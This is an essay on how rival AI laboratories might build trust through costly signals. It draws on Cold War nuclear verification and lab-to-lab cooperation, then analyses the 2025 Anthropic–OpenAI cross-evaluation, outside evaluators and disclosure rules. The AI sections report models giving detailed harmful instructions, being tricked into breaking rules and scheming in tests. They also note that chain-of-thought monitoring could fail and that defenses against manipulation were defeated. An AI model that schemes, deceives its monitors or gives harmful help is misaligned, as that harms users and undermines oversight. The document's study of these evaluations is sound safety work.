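A company that joins one undemanding exercise for publicity will probably join the next twelve for publicity too, so repeating the exercise is likely to reveal little more about its intentions. If the company made a fresh decision each time, 13 undemanding exercises would reveal about as much as a single demanding exercise. Where distrust is deep, even demanding exercises build trust slowly. A laboratory that starts out 10% confident in its rival's good intentions would be 31% confident after one, 64%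 after two and 88% after three, assuming each is a separate test of those intentions.

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Two laboratories could draw different conclusions from the same action by a rival, because one thinks a dishonest company would never have done it and the other thinks a clever dishonest company would.

### Why expense is not enough

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy but suspicious rivals can reassure each other through costly signals if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy rivals are. This condition is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that any large sacrifice proves sincerity.

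The slow-or-race payoffs show why it doesn't. Suppose a sacrifice would persuade the rival to slow down instead of racing. A company that prefers mutual restraint would then gain 2 (a payoff of 4 instead of 2), but a company that plans to race ahead would gain 3 (5 instead of 2). If making the sacrifice reduces a company's payoff by 2.5, only the company that plans to race will make it. Simply spending money on safety could therefore be worse than useless as a signal. The act has to harm an untrustworthy company more than a trustworthy one. Opening the records of past safety incidents, for example, does little harm to a company that has reported its incidents accurately but a great deal to one that has hidden them.

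In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects. This doesn't show that suspicious parties will usually manage to cooperate. The experimenters also fixed the payoffs, whereas an AI laboratory has to guess what its rival wants.

In a later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that two well-meaning states can drive each other into hostility without either reasoning badly. But he thought distrust usually grows when at least one side deserves it, so most such spirals are not tragic misunderstandings. If this is also true of AI laboratories, more evidence about a rival will often confirm a laboratory's suspicions.

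### Small steps, announced in advance

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War should go first by making a series of small concessions. It would announce each one beforehand, invite the other side to respond, and carry it out on schedule even without a promise in return. The steps had to be varied, easy to check, and too small to endanger the country that took them. If the other side responded, the next steps could be bolder. If it exploited them, the first side would resist and then try again. Osgood called the plan GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.

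Its supporters often cite the events of 1963. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. The Soviet press printed the speech, several small concessions followed on both sides, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty against atmospheric tests. But the United States had finished a long series of tests the year before, so it gave up little by pausing. The Cuban missile crisis had also just given both governments a strong reason to reduce tensions, so they might have reached the treaty anyway.

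Kydd's theory points to a more general weakness in Osgood's plan. Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe, but an untrustworthy rival could take safe steps too, so they reveal little about whether it can be trusted. A patient opponent could match every small concession and cheat only when the stakes became large. A very suspicious one could dismiss the concessions as tricks, or take them as a sign that pressure was working. Osgood would answer that the steps grow, with the first few starting a conversation and the later ones testing the rival.

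Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators early, and OpenAI then said it would do the same. This had the form of an opening exchange in such a series. The next step would have to be riskier. For instance, one company could announce that it will hold back a particular model for 30 days, and extend the delay if a competitor does the same. But an AI company could permanently lose customers during a month's delay, while few of the concessions Osgood had in mind would have caused a superpower any permanent loss.

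### What makes an exercise costly for the right company

Lending a rival an unreleased model exposes the lender's plans and weaknesses, whether or not the lender is honest. The loan is therefore evidence of honesty only if a dishonest company would have more to lose, perhaps because it has told regulators that the model lacks a dangerous ability that competent testers would find within a day.

Unfavourable results reveal most about the host company when it agrees to their publication before knowing what they are. If it can read the report before deciding whether to release it, every company will release only favourable reports. If the partners agree beforehand that the visitor may publish whatever it finds, after allowing time to fix dangerous flaws, a company with something to hide has a reason not to take part. An honest company with a poor model also has a reason to decline, though, so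 willingness to publish may show confidence in the model (ability) rather than a principled commitment to openness (integrity).

Access also reveals more when the host cannot withdraw it at will. A company that can end a visit at any time can cooperate fully until the testers get close to something awkward. It takes a greater risk if it commits to six months of access or lets an outside body control the accounts the testers use.

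How a rival behaves during the work may reveal more than its decision to join. The other lab can see whether the rival's engineers answer questions they would rather avoid, and whether they point out a testing mistake that favoured their own model. An untrustworthy company can prepare for the questions it expects, so the most useful evidence is how it responds to events it didn't anticipate.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

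The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it. Each accused the other of cheating, and about 160 such claims were on file in Geneva. The Americans estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. President Reagan wanted to use CORRTEX, a more direct method that required the Americans to bring equipment to the Soviet test site.

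In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), American participants explain how to measure a nuclear explosion's yield with a cable. Engineers lower the cable into a hole near the device, track how fast the shock wave travels along it, and calculate the yield from that speed. The calculation depends on the rock, so scientists also test samples to see how shock waves pass through it. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods, and for a year and a half the delegations in Geneva did little but look at each other across the table.

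The two governments broke the deadlock by agreeing to test the methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries measured one American explosion in Nevada, on 17 August, and one Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. At each site, both teams took their own measurements close to the device, then exchanged data. The results agreed well. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that the Soviets had invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. On the day of the second explosion, the American government said the experiments should allow the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

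The experiment gave each side evidence about two grounds for trusting the other, ability and integrity. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, shipped two oscilloscopes more powerful than the agreement allowed anyone to use, and the Americans had nothing comparable. The American physicist Don Eilers thought he sent them to show that the Soviets had good technology. The evidence of integrity was weaker, because a government that had been testing above the limit could easily have stayed below it on the one day when foreigners were watching. Agreeing to admit them repeatedly for future tests was a much stronger signal, because a government that was cheating would have had more to lose by agreeing.

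The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Mikhailov as saying that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. He told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that being able to put faces to those cities made a big difference. These are the memories of people who were proud to have taken part in a success. They are good evidence that the scientists came to respect each other, but weaker evidence that this respect got the treaty ratified, since the governments already wanted the treaty when they sent the scientists.

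Some of the most useful evidence had arrived before any official cooperation. Los Alamos scientists had read Soviet papers on high-energy generators and, at the US Air Force's request, built a copy of one designed by Alexander Pavlovskii. It worked better than Pavlovskii had reported in one respect and less well in another. This was a check on a rival's honesty that required neither the rival's permission nor any goodwill. (Pavlovskii later asked the Americans why they hadn't just ordered one.)

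### American and Russian laboratories after the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear material badly protected. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem in the White House, describes the response in a chapter of *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021). One building in Moscow held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb behind a fence overgrown with weeds. Yet official talks moved slowly because American officials wanted to inspect sites that the Russian government considered secret. Russian security managers had spent their careers keeping American spies out of them.

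The laboratories made faster progress. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, exchanged visits with Russian laboratory directors in 1992, and their scientists began with joint research on powerful magnetic fields. In 1994 Hecker proposed that the same laboratories work together on securing nuclear material. Spending on the effort rose from $2 million that year to more than $100 million in 1997.

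The partners found ways to check work that the Americans were not allowed to see. At the most sensitive sites, Russian staff supplied photographs and records of equipment use. For some warhead stores, the two sides later kept a camera in a jointly sealed box. During an audit they unlocked the box, and a Russian officer photographed the new fences and sensors. Sometimes the Americans gave the officer a unique object to include in the picture, to show that it was taken at that place and time. Neither side had to trust the other completely, and the Russians kept most of their secrets.

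In 1997 new managers at the US Department of Energy broke the earlier agreement by deciding to pay only for projects that Americans could inspect in person. Bunn writes that this betrayed Russian experts who had assured their security services that the Americans would be reliable partners. Joint work at the factories that assembled nuclear weapons stopped and never resumed. The Russians' judgement of the American scientists may have been accurate, but the scientists did not control the policy. Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who had taken part in the joint research, also pointed to American rebuffs and broken promises.

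Work with the Russian navy survived. The small American team had kept the same members and respected the navy's secrecy. In 1998 its leader, Byron Gardner, met a Russian admiral in a Moscow bar and, without permission from Washington, proposed extending the work to the navy's nuclear warheads. The admiral promised to email a one-word answer, which was "da" (yes). Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, considers the decision to let Americans into the warhead stores an incredible risk for the navy's commander and proof of how far trust had grown.

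It was probably the programme's clearest costly signal, but money makes it harder to interpret. The Americans paid for most of the improvements at a time when some Russian nuclear workers went months without wages, so a struggling institute might have welcomed the visitors whatever it thought of them. Cooperation became harder as Russia's economy recovered and its security services gained influence, and many Russians who had not taken part remembered the programme as a humiliation.

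The programme almost ended in 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea, Washington cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, and Moscow responded by suspending nearly all the joint security work. *Back to the Future*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes Russia's suspension of a scientific agreement in 2016 as a crushing blow. Roth thinks it mattered less, since no work was taking place under the agreement by then. In 2015, Hecker's Russian co-editors on a history of the programme told him that the political situation no longer allowed them to publish it together as a single book.

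Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, maintains that the scientists built trust and goodwill that their countries could still use. He may be right, and the joint work certainly produced better locks, alarms and inventories, which kept protecting uranium after the friendships had lost their political value. But both governments forbade their weapons scientists to meet, and the scientists could not override that ban, however much they trusted each other.

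### The exchange with China and the Cox Report

American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) lists building mutual trust among the exchange's official aims. Unlike the Russian programme, the exchange sent no money abroad, and each side contributed its own staff and equipment. The main project was a 1998 demonstration near Beijing of technology for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

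A rival's refusal to work together can be hard to interpret. In 1996 the Americans proposed that they and the Chinese study seismic signals from mining, which would have made it easier to tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. A Chinese institute declined because it feared that the data might reveal the yields of past tests. A country with something to hide would refuse, but so would an honest one that wanted to keep its military secrets. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith when trustworthy parties have more reasons to refuse.

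The exchange grew out of visits that had already given the Americans a rare view of China's programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts that when five Americans toured the Lop Nur test site in 1990, their hosts knew three of them had links to intelligence work. The American Foreign Service Association notes that what visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons.

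Even so, the visitors missed a lot. Hecker led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994 and found the scientists candid, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. They said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, they exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. In a later history, the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang concludes that this test served to prove the main principles of a more advanced generation of warheads, which the hosts had not mentioned.

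A US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons. It also alleged that the laboratory visits had made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised this risk from the beginning and taken steps to control it, which the committee did not discuss. Di Capua worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories involved, and was partly defending its programme.

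A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah was more measured. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons development. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it warned against abandoning scientific contacts without weighing their value. Hecker says nobody has ever proved that Chinese spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos, though he ran the laboratory for most of the 1990s and, unlike the panel, has an obvious interest in the question.

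China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The Chinese scientists cared about the wording because the report had led people in China, even friends and relatives, to believe that the scientists had stolen their achievements. The two sides never agreed on a letter, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange, although civilian institutes continued to work together.

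Joint work had given the partners a new way to hurt each other. Once espionage became a public issue, ordinary visits and friendships looked suspicious in hindsight, and few officials wanted to defend them. The same suspicion could arise between two AI companies if one launches a surprisingly good model a few months after a joint exercise. The other company would need a record of who saw what, either to clear its partner or to accuse it with good reason, and both companies would have to keep that record from the first day.

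### When checking builds trust

Reagan liked to repeat the Russian proverb "trust but verify". In the short run, though, anyone who verifies does not really trust. CORRTEX, for example, let the United States accept a treaty without believing Soviet statements about yields.

But checks can build trust in other matters, provided that the other side could have behaved badly. Suppose a rival says it has repaired a flaw. That statement alone is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy company would say the same. But suppose a trustworthy company actually makes such repairs 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 60% of the time. If the laboratory initially sees a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy, one check confirming a repair raises that chance to 61%, and three such checks on separate repairs raise it to 80%. Watching every repair as it happened would reveal much less,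 because even an untrustworthy company would probably make the repairs while being watched, just as it would obey a rule backed by a heavy fine.

Occasional, unpredictable checks reveal more about a rival than constant inspection does, but constant inspection is better at preventing harm. A laboratory that fears a catastrophe should choose constant inspection and accept that it will learn less. It can get some of both benefits by examining old records, which show how a company acted when it did not expect to be inspected. Investigations after accidents, such as METR's after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, offer a chance to do this.

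Hosts also judge inspectors by their conduct. American demands for access in 1997 did damage because they went beyond what the two sides had agreed. The sealed cameras worked because both sides had helped design the procedure and kept to it. A laboratory that looks only where it has permission, and tells nobody what it saw, gives its host a reason to let it see more next time.

### How AI companies differ from weapons laboratories

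The scientists in Nevada could measure whether an explosion had exceeded the treaty limit of 150 kilotons. AI companies have no treaty between them, and many of their safety promises are too vague to check. Two laboratories could therefore test a model thoroughly, agree on every result and still disagree about whether its maker had kept its word. They would learn more about each other's integrity if they made narrower promises, for example that nobody inside the company will use a new model for research until specified tests are complete. A visitor with access to the records could check that promise by comparing the dates of the tests with the date the model was first used for research.

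Safety work is harder to separate from secrets in AI than it was in nuclear testing. American and Soviet engineers designed devices that stopped the cables used to measure explosions from picking up classified information about the bomb, but no such device can hide a model's capabilities from the people who test it. AI companies also compete for customers, which the weapons laboratories did not, and a leak can hurt a company within weeks even if the person responsible meant no harm.

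Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. The method the two countries tested in 1988 was still good enough to measure an American explosion in 1992, but a laboratory's report on a rival's model may describe a product that the rival will replace within months. What the laboratory learned about the rival's conduct should last longer. If the rival described its own tests accurately and made the fixes it had promised, that remains relevant until its leaders or incentives change.

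AI companies have a great advantage in being able to repeat their tests cheaply. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two explosions, one of which cost $25 million. Software engineers can run thousands of tests in a day, and a laboratory can buy access to a rival's released products and check published claims without asking anyone, much as Los Alamos did when it copied Pavlovskii's generator. Frequent small checks of this kind can show whether a company's public statements are accurate, though not what it does with the models it keeps to itself. A laboratory that has caught its rival misdescribing a product on sale has little reason to believe what the rival says about models it hasn't released.

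## Shared evaluations and joint red-teaming

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, the closest AI companies have come to the joint nuclear measurements of 1988. The tests found weaknesses, and both companies published their results even though they had since fallen out over commercial access to Claude. But the exercise required little of either company, nobody measured trust before or after it, and the two do not appear to have repeated it by early December 2026.

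### How the two companies tested each other

Each company tested the other's publicly released models with safety tests it already used on its own. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answered directly, and o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that worked through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with their reasoning switched on. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* dates the work to June and early July.

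The testers used an API, which lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model itself. These can include separate programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones. With all the safeguards running, the testers might have learned how well the screening worked, but not what the model would do if a dangerous request got through.

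OpenAI designed its tests to find what kinds of bad behaviour the models might attempt, not to estimate how often they would cause harm in ordinary use. The tests were deliberately hard, so a high failure rate does not mean customers often saw the same failure.

A computer program graded many of the answers, and it made mistakes. In one set of tests, OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and Claude scored slightly worse than OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The program tended to mark an answer as a failure when a model steered the user towards something harmless instead of flatly refusing, and it made this error more often with Claude. Both companies published their reports on 27 August 2025.

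### What the tests found

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse when Anthropic's testers asked for help with clearly harmful projects, and sometimes gave detailed instructions. In OpenAI's own tests, these two models were also the easiest to trick into breaking their rules. A weakness that two companies find with different tests is unlikely to be a quirk of either company's methods.

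OpenAI tested the Claude models for hallucination, which is when a model presents something false as fact. On hard questions, with no way to look anything up, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, but they were still often wrong when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements.

It is not obvious which behaviour is better. On 100 hard questions, a cautious model might decline 70 and answer 12 of the other 30 correctly, making 18 false statements. A bolder model might decline 10, answer 35 correctly and make 55 false statements. A company will prefer the bolder model if it counts correct answers and the cautious one if it counts false statements. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) that the right balance was probably in between,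 with OpenAI's models refusing more and Anthropic's less.

Claude did best at following a service operator's instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them. But OpenAI's red-teamers had found those conversations by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, then replayed them to Claude. Suppose two equally robust models are each vulnerable to a random 100 of 1,000 possible attacks. If testers collect the 100 that beat the first model, only about 10 of them will work on the second. The bias can also favor the company's own models, because a company that has used a test for months has had time to train its models to pass it. OpenAI warned against treating the scores as an exact comparison, partly for such reasons.

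In tests of scheming, where a model might deceive people to pursue its own aims, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, so these results are not a guide to the products on sale in late 2026.

### How much trust the exchange could build

The exchange met some of Allport's conditions better than others.

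| Allport's condition | How far the exchange met it |
|---|---|
| Equal status | Largely. Each company tested the other's released models, relaxed some safeguards and published on the same day. |
| Common goals | Partly. Both wanted safer models and public credit, but their products competed for the same customers. |
| Cooperation | Weakly. The companies arranged access together but ran their tests separately. |
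| Support of authorities | Yes inside the companies, which gave access and published officially. The exchange was voluntary, with no regulator behind it. |

Of the four conditions, cooperation was the least well met, because the testers depended on one another as little as the mixing-room workers in the Indian food factory did. Meeting all four would probably not have added much trust.

The exchange was also a weak signal of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy company could have accepted the same terms for the publicity. Customers could already use the models involved, and each tester chose its own tests. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before Anthropic's criticisms of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared, so it could reply that its new model was better. The exchange was still riskier than a press release, because each company gave a competitor access with weaker safeguards and had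 to rely on it to describe the results fairly.

How the companies behaved during the work is more informative. OpenAI checked Claude's scores by hand and explained why most of its own apparent lead was not real, when it could have published the raw scores without comment. It also reported the tests on which Claude did best, and an OpenAI model got the best marks in Anthropic's tests. This is modest evidence of integrity. The companies gave up little by acting this way, but a company that joined only to embarrass its rival would probably have acted differently.

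Nobody appears to have asked staff at either company how much they trusted the other before or after the exchange. Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both told Zeff that they wanted more joint testing and hoped other laboratories would do the same. But both already supported the exchange, and they may have trusted each other's companies just as much before it began.

### The dispute over access to Claude

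On 1 August, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using the programming tool Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbade customers from using Claude to build competing products.

OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called it "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems in order to measure progress and improve safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes her statement from WIRED, in which she also called Anthropic's decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. According to Zeff, the team that lost access was not the one involved in the joint tests, and Zaremba called the two events unrelated.

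Anthropic promised that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But when WIRED asked how the new restriction would affect that work, Anthropic did not clarify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Almost four weeks later, Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep having access, which suggests the question was not fully settled. Neither company has publicly described what happened next.

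Safety testing is hard to separate from product development. According to The Decoder's account of WIRED's reporting, OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing, and the handling of requests about self-harm and other dangerous subjects. OpenAI could then adjust its models based on the results. Making such adjustments is a large part of the purpose of safety testing, but a model that handles dangerous requests better is also a better product. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore both have described their motives honestly and still disagreed about whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

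The joint tests did not make Anthropic lenient towards OpenAI in their commercial dispute a few weeks later. But the companies still published their reports together, so they were able to keep the safety work separate from the rest of their relationship.

Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI had not otherwise improved by June 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reported that executives at both companies had pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans as the two prepared to sell shares. Some banks had to build internal barriers between the teams advising each company.

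### Why no second exchange followed

Carlini had hoped that joint tests would become more regular, but the only known attempt at another round failed. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic in Talks to Stress-Test Each Other*, a Chinese summary of the article, says that earlier that year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a contract for a series of tests. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

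The companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a news summary quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). One company may have lost confidence in the other, but the lawyers may equally have disagreed about liability, or the staff may have been too busy. The terms of the deal are slightly more informative than its failure. Although the first exchange had gone well, the terms brought the companies no closer to showing each other unreleased models. If either company's trust had grown a great deal, it might have offered more.

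The idea has become more popular. Musk proposed something similar at a conference in September, and Suleyman called it "the smartest safety idea in months". That month, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. None of this had led to another published exchange by early December, and no other pair of laboratories is known to have held one.

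Laboratories can also test rivals' released models without a partnership. Anthropic's list of its alignment research up to July 2026 includes only one exchange with OpenAI, but several studies of other companies' models. For one of these studies, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that models from four companies, and even different models from the same company, often made very different choices. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models. This partly addresses OpenAI's complaint that the 2025 tests would have been easier with more standard tools.

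Such studies may find as many flaws as a joint exercise on released models, and nobody has to negotiate a contract. But Anthropic can't learn from them whether OpenAI will answer an awkward question, keep information confidential or fix a fault a competitor points out.

### What a rival's red team adds

The practical case for red-teaming by a rival is that its engineers build similar systems and know where those systems tend to go wrong. They will find more new flaws if their methods differ from those of the company's own testers. If the company's testers find 80 of 100 serious flaws, a rival's team that finds half of all flaws, independently of the first team, will catch about 10 of the remaining 20. If it looks in mostly the same places, it may catch only two or three.

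The 2025 exchange suggests that the two laboratories' safety work overlaps considerably. OpenAI wrote that many of Anthropic's tests matched its own research priorities and that they mostly revealed weaknesses it was already working on. It found the less familiar tests useful, including those on whistleblowing and on strange behaviour that fits no usual category. Laboratories with similar methods would therefore gain more by asking each other for new tests than by exchanging their standard ones.

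The same expertise creates risks. A rival that finds a weakness could advertise it to customers, or use what it learns about the model's strengths to improve its own model. Ehsan also warns of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. A visitor with API access can collect those answers. The abandoned agreement's promise not to keep data would have reduced this risk, and a host can limit how many requests a visitor sends.

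Liability is a less obvious problem. If a competitor warns a laboratory about a flaw and the laboratory releases the model anyway, anyone harmed can use the warning in court. Ehsan, writing for investors, quotes Musk as saying that the liability "would be enormous", and concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because a company that stays out avoids creating such a record. Ehsan also concludes that only a rule that applies to every company would solve the problem.

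But the same liability could make joint testing a better signal. Suppose an unrepaired flaw has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit, which would cost the company $200 million if nobody had warned it and $1 billion if a rival had. The warning then raises the expected cost of releasing the model unrepaired from $2 million to $10 million. If the repair costs $5 million, a company that cares only about money will make it after a warning but not before. A company that always repairs serious flaws loses nothing by being warned, while one that had planned to leave them unrepaired has a reason to avoid joint testing.

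This works only if the warnings are significant and accurate. A rival could send hundreds of trivial warnings to slow a competitor down, or label an ordinary mistake a grave danger. Even a careful company cannot fix every flaw before a release, so it would need to record why it judged some less urgent. Lawyers for an honest laboratory could reasonably advise against the arrangement, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the collapse of the 2026 deal.

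### Papers by staff of several laboratories

Researchers from competing laboratories also write papers together, which is much easier than testing each other's products. In May 2023, staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits proposed a framework for testing advanced models in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described the framework as a possible basis for an industry-wide effort. The paper called for testing whether a model can do serious harm and whether it is inclined to. Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on inclinations when they tested each other's models two years later.

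*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) had about 40 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It dealt with the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. People or programs can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it. The authors warned that such monitoring might not remain possible, because some training methods could make the reasoning harder to read or less honest. They asked developers to measure how well their models can be monitored and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release them.

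Signing such a paper reveals no secrets and requires almost nothing of an employer, so it is weak evidence of good intentions. But it can make later conduct easier to judge. Once researchers at four companies have agreed that developers should protect readable reasoning, each company can ask whether the others do so. The researchers could not commit their employers to anything, but some of them, including Zaremba, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had more influence than most red-teamers.

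*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 methods that others had published for protecting models against manipulation. It defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Such a project can let laboratories share red-teaming methods and credit without the results harming any author's employer. It would be a sensible first task for two laboratories that are nervous about testing each other. It may not reveal much about how trust begins, though, because coauthors from different companies often already know each other. Carlini, for example, had worked at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic.

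### Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Government testers have had access that rival laboratories have not given each other. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. They compared o1 with several other models, including Claude. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is called the AI Security Institute.

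An intermediary of this kind reduces how much laboratories need to trust one another. Each has to believe only that the tester is competent, keeps secrets and treats everyone alike. It also reduces the number of agreements needed. Five laboratories testing one another would need ten bilateral agreements, whereas a single tester would need five.

When an outside body such as CAISI does the testing, the laboratories learn less about each other's behaviour, because only the tester sees how a company responds to bad news. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in one of its products and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A competitor would find this more convincing if CAISI regularly published how long every company took to fix such flaws. Each laboratory could use that record as evidence of its rivals' conduct without having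 to like or meet them.

Whether outside testers may publish their findings is now in dispute. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a September letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to accept. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

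According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Conceal AI Risks*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters investigation, the measures under consideration included supervision by company staff and a ban on evaluators working for several competing laboratories. The ban would protect secrets, since an evaluator who sees two companies' methods might carry ideas from one to the other. But it would also prevent any evaluator from comparing the companies, which is the main way an intermediary can build trust between them. If one evaluating organisation used a separate team for each company, with the same tests and report format, it would preserve most of the secrecy and most of the ability to compare them.

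Some people also doubt the evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has supported much work on the dangers of AI. A laboratory that thinks an evaluator sympathises with a competitor will discount favourable reports about that competitor. A laboratory may instead suspect officials at government institutes of favouring companies with friends in power. Findings would be harder to dismiss if two evaluators with different allegiances agreed on them.

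### Rules for red-teaming between rivals

A future exchange could avoid some of the trouble of 2025 by separating safety access from ordinary commercial access. The host would create accounts for named testers to use only in the exercise, and the visitor would keep those testers away from the teams that design its new models. The agreement should state who may see the results and whether the visitor may use them to improve its own safety training. If the companies later fell out over something else, they could leave these accounts open, and each would know the other had done so by choice.

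A company that uses only its own tests can favour problems that its models handle well, but if both companies use only an agreed set, both can prepare for it. It is better to combine common tests, which an outside body writes and keeps secret until the day of testing, with time for the visiting testers to explore as they like. Each side should also let the other rerun a sample of its tests and read the graded answers, because an honest tester could easily publish a false accusation, as OpenAI's experience with its grading program shows.

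Disclosure needs a timetable. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days for a repair. A fixed period gives the host time to act but prevents it from delaying disclosure indefinitely. Unlike ordinary software, a model may need new training to repair a flaw, and several companies' models often share the same weakness. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommended a system for passing reports to every developer a flaw might affect. Even after the delay, a public report can leave out how to exploit a flaw while stating how serious it was and whether the host repaired it.

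The host should be able to correct factual errors and print a reply, but not to remove findings, except for details that would help an attacker or expose a real trade secret. An outside arbiter could decide what counts as a trade secret. Both reports should appear on the same day, as they did in 2025, because a company that publishes first gets several days of good publicity that hurts its partner. The partners should also promise not to use the results in advertising. Between competitors, this rule, which would be minor in most agreements, is an early test of whether each will keep a promise that means giving up a small advantage.

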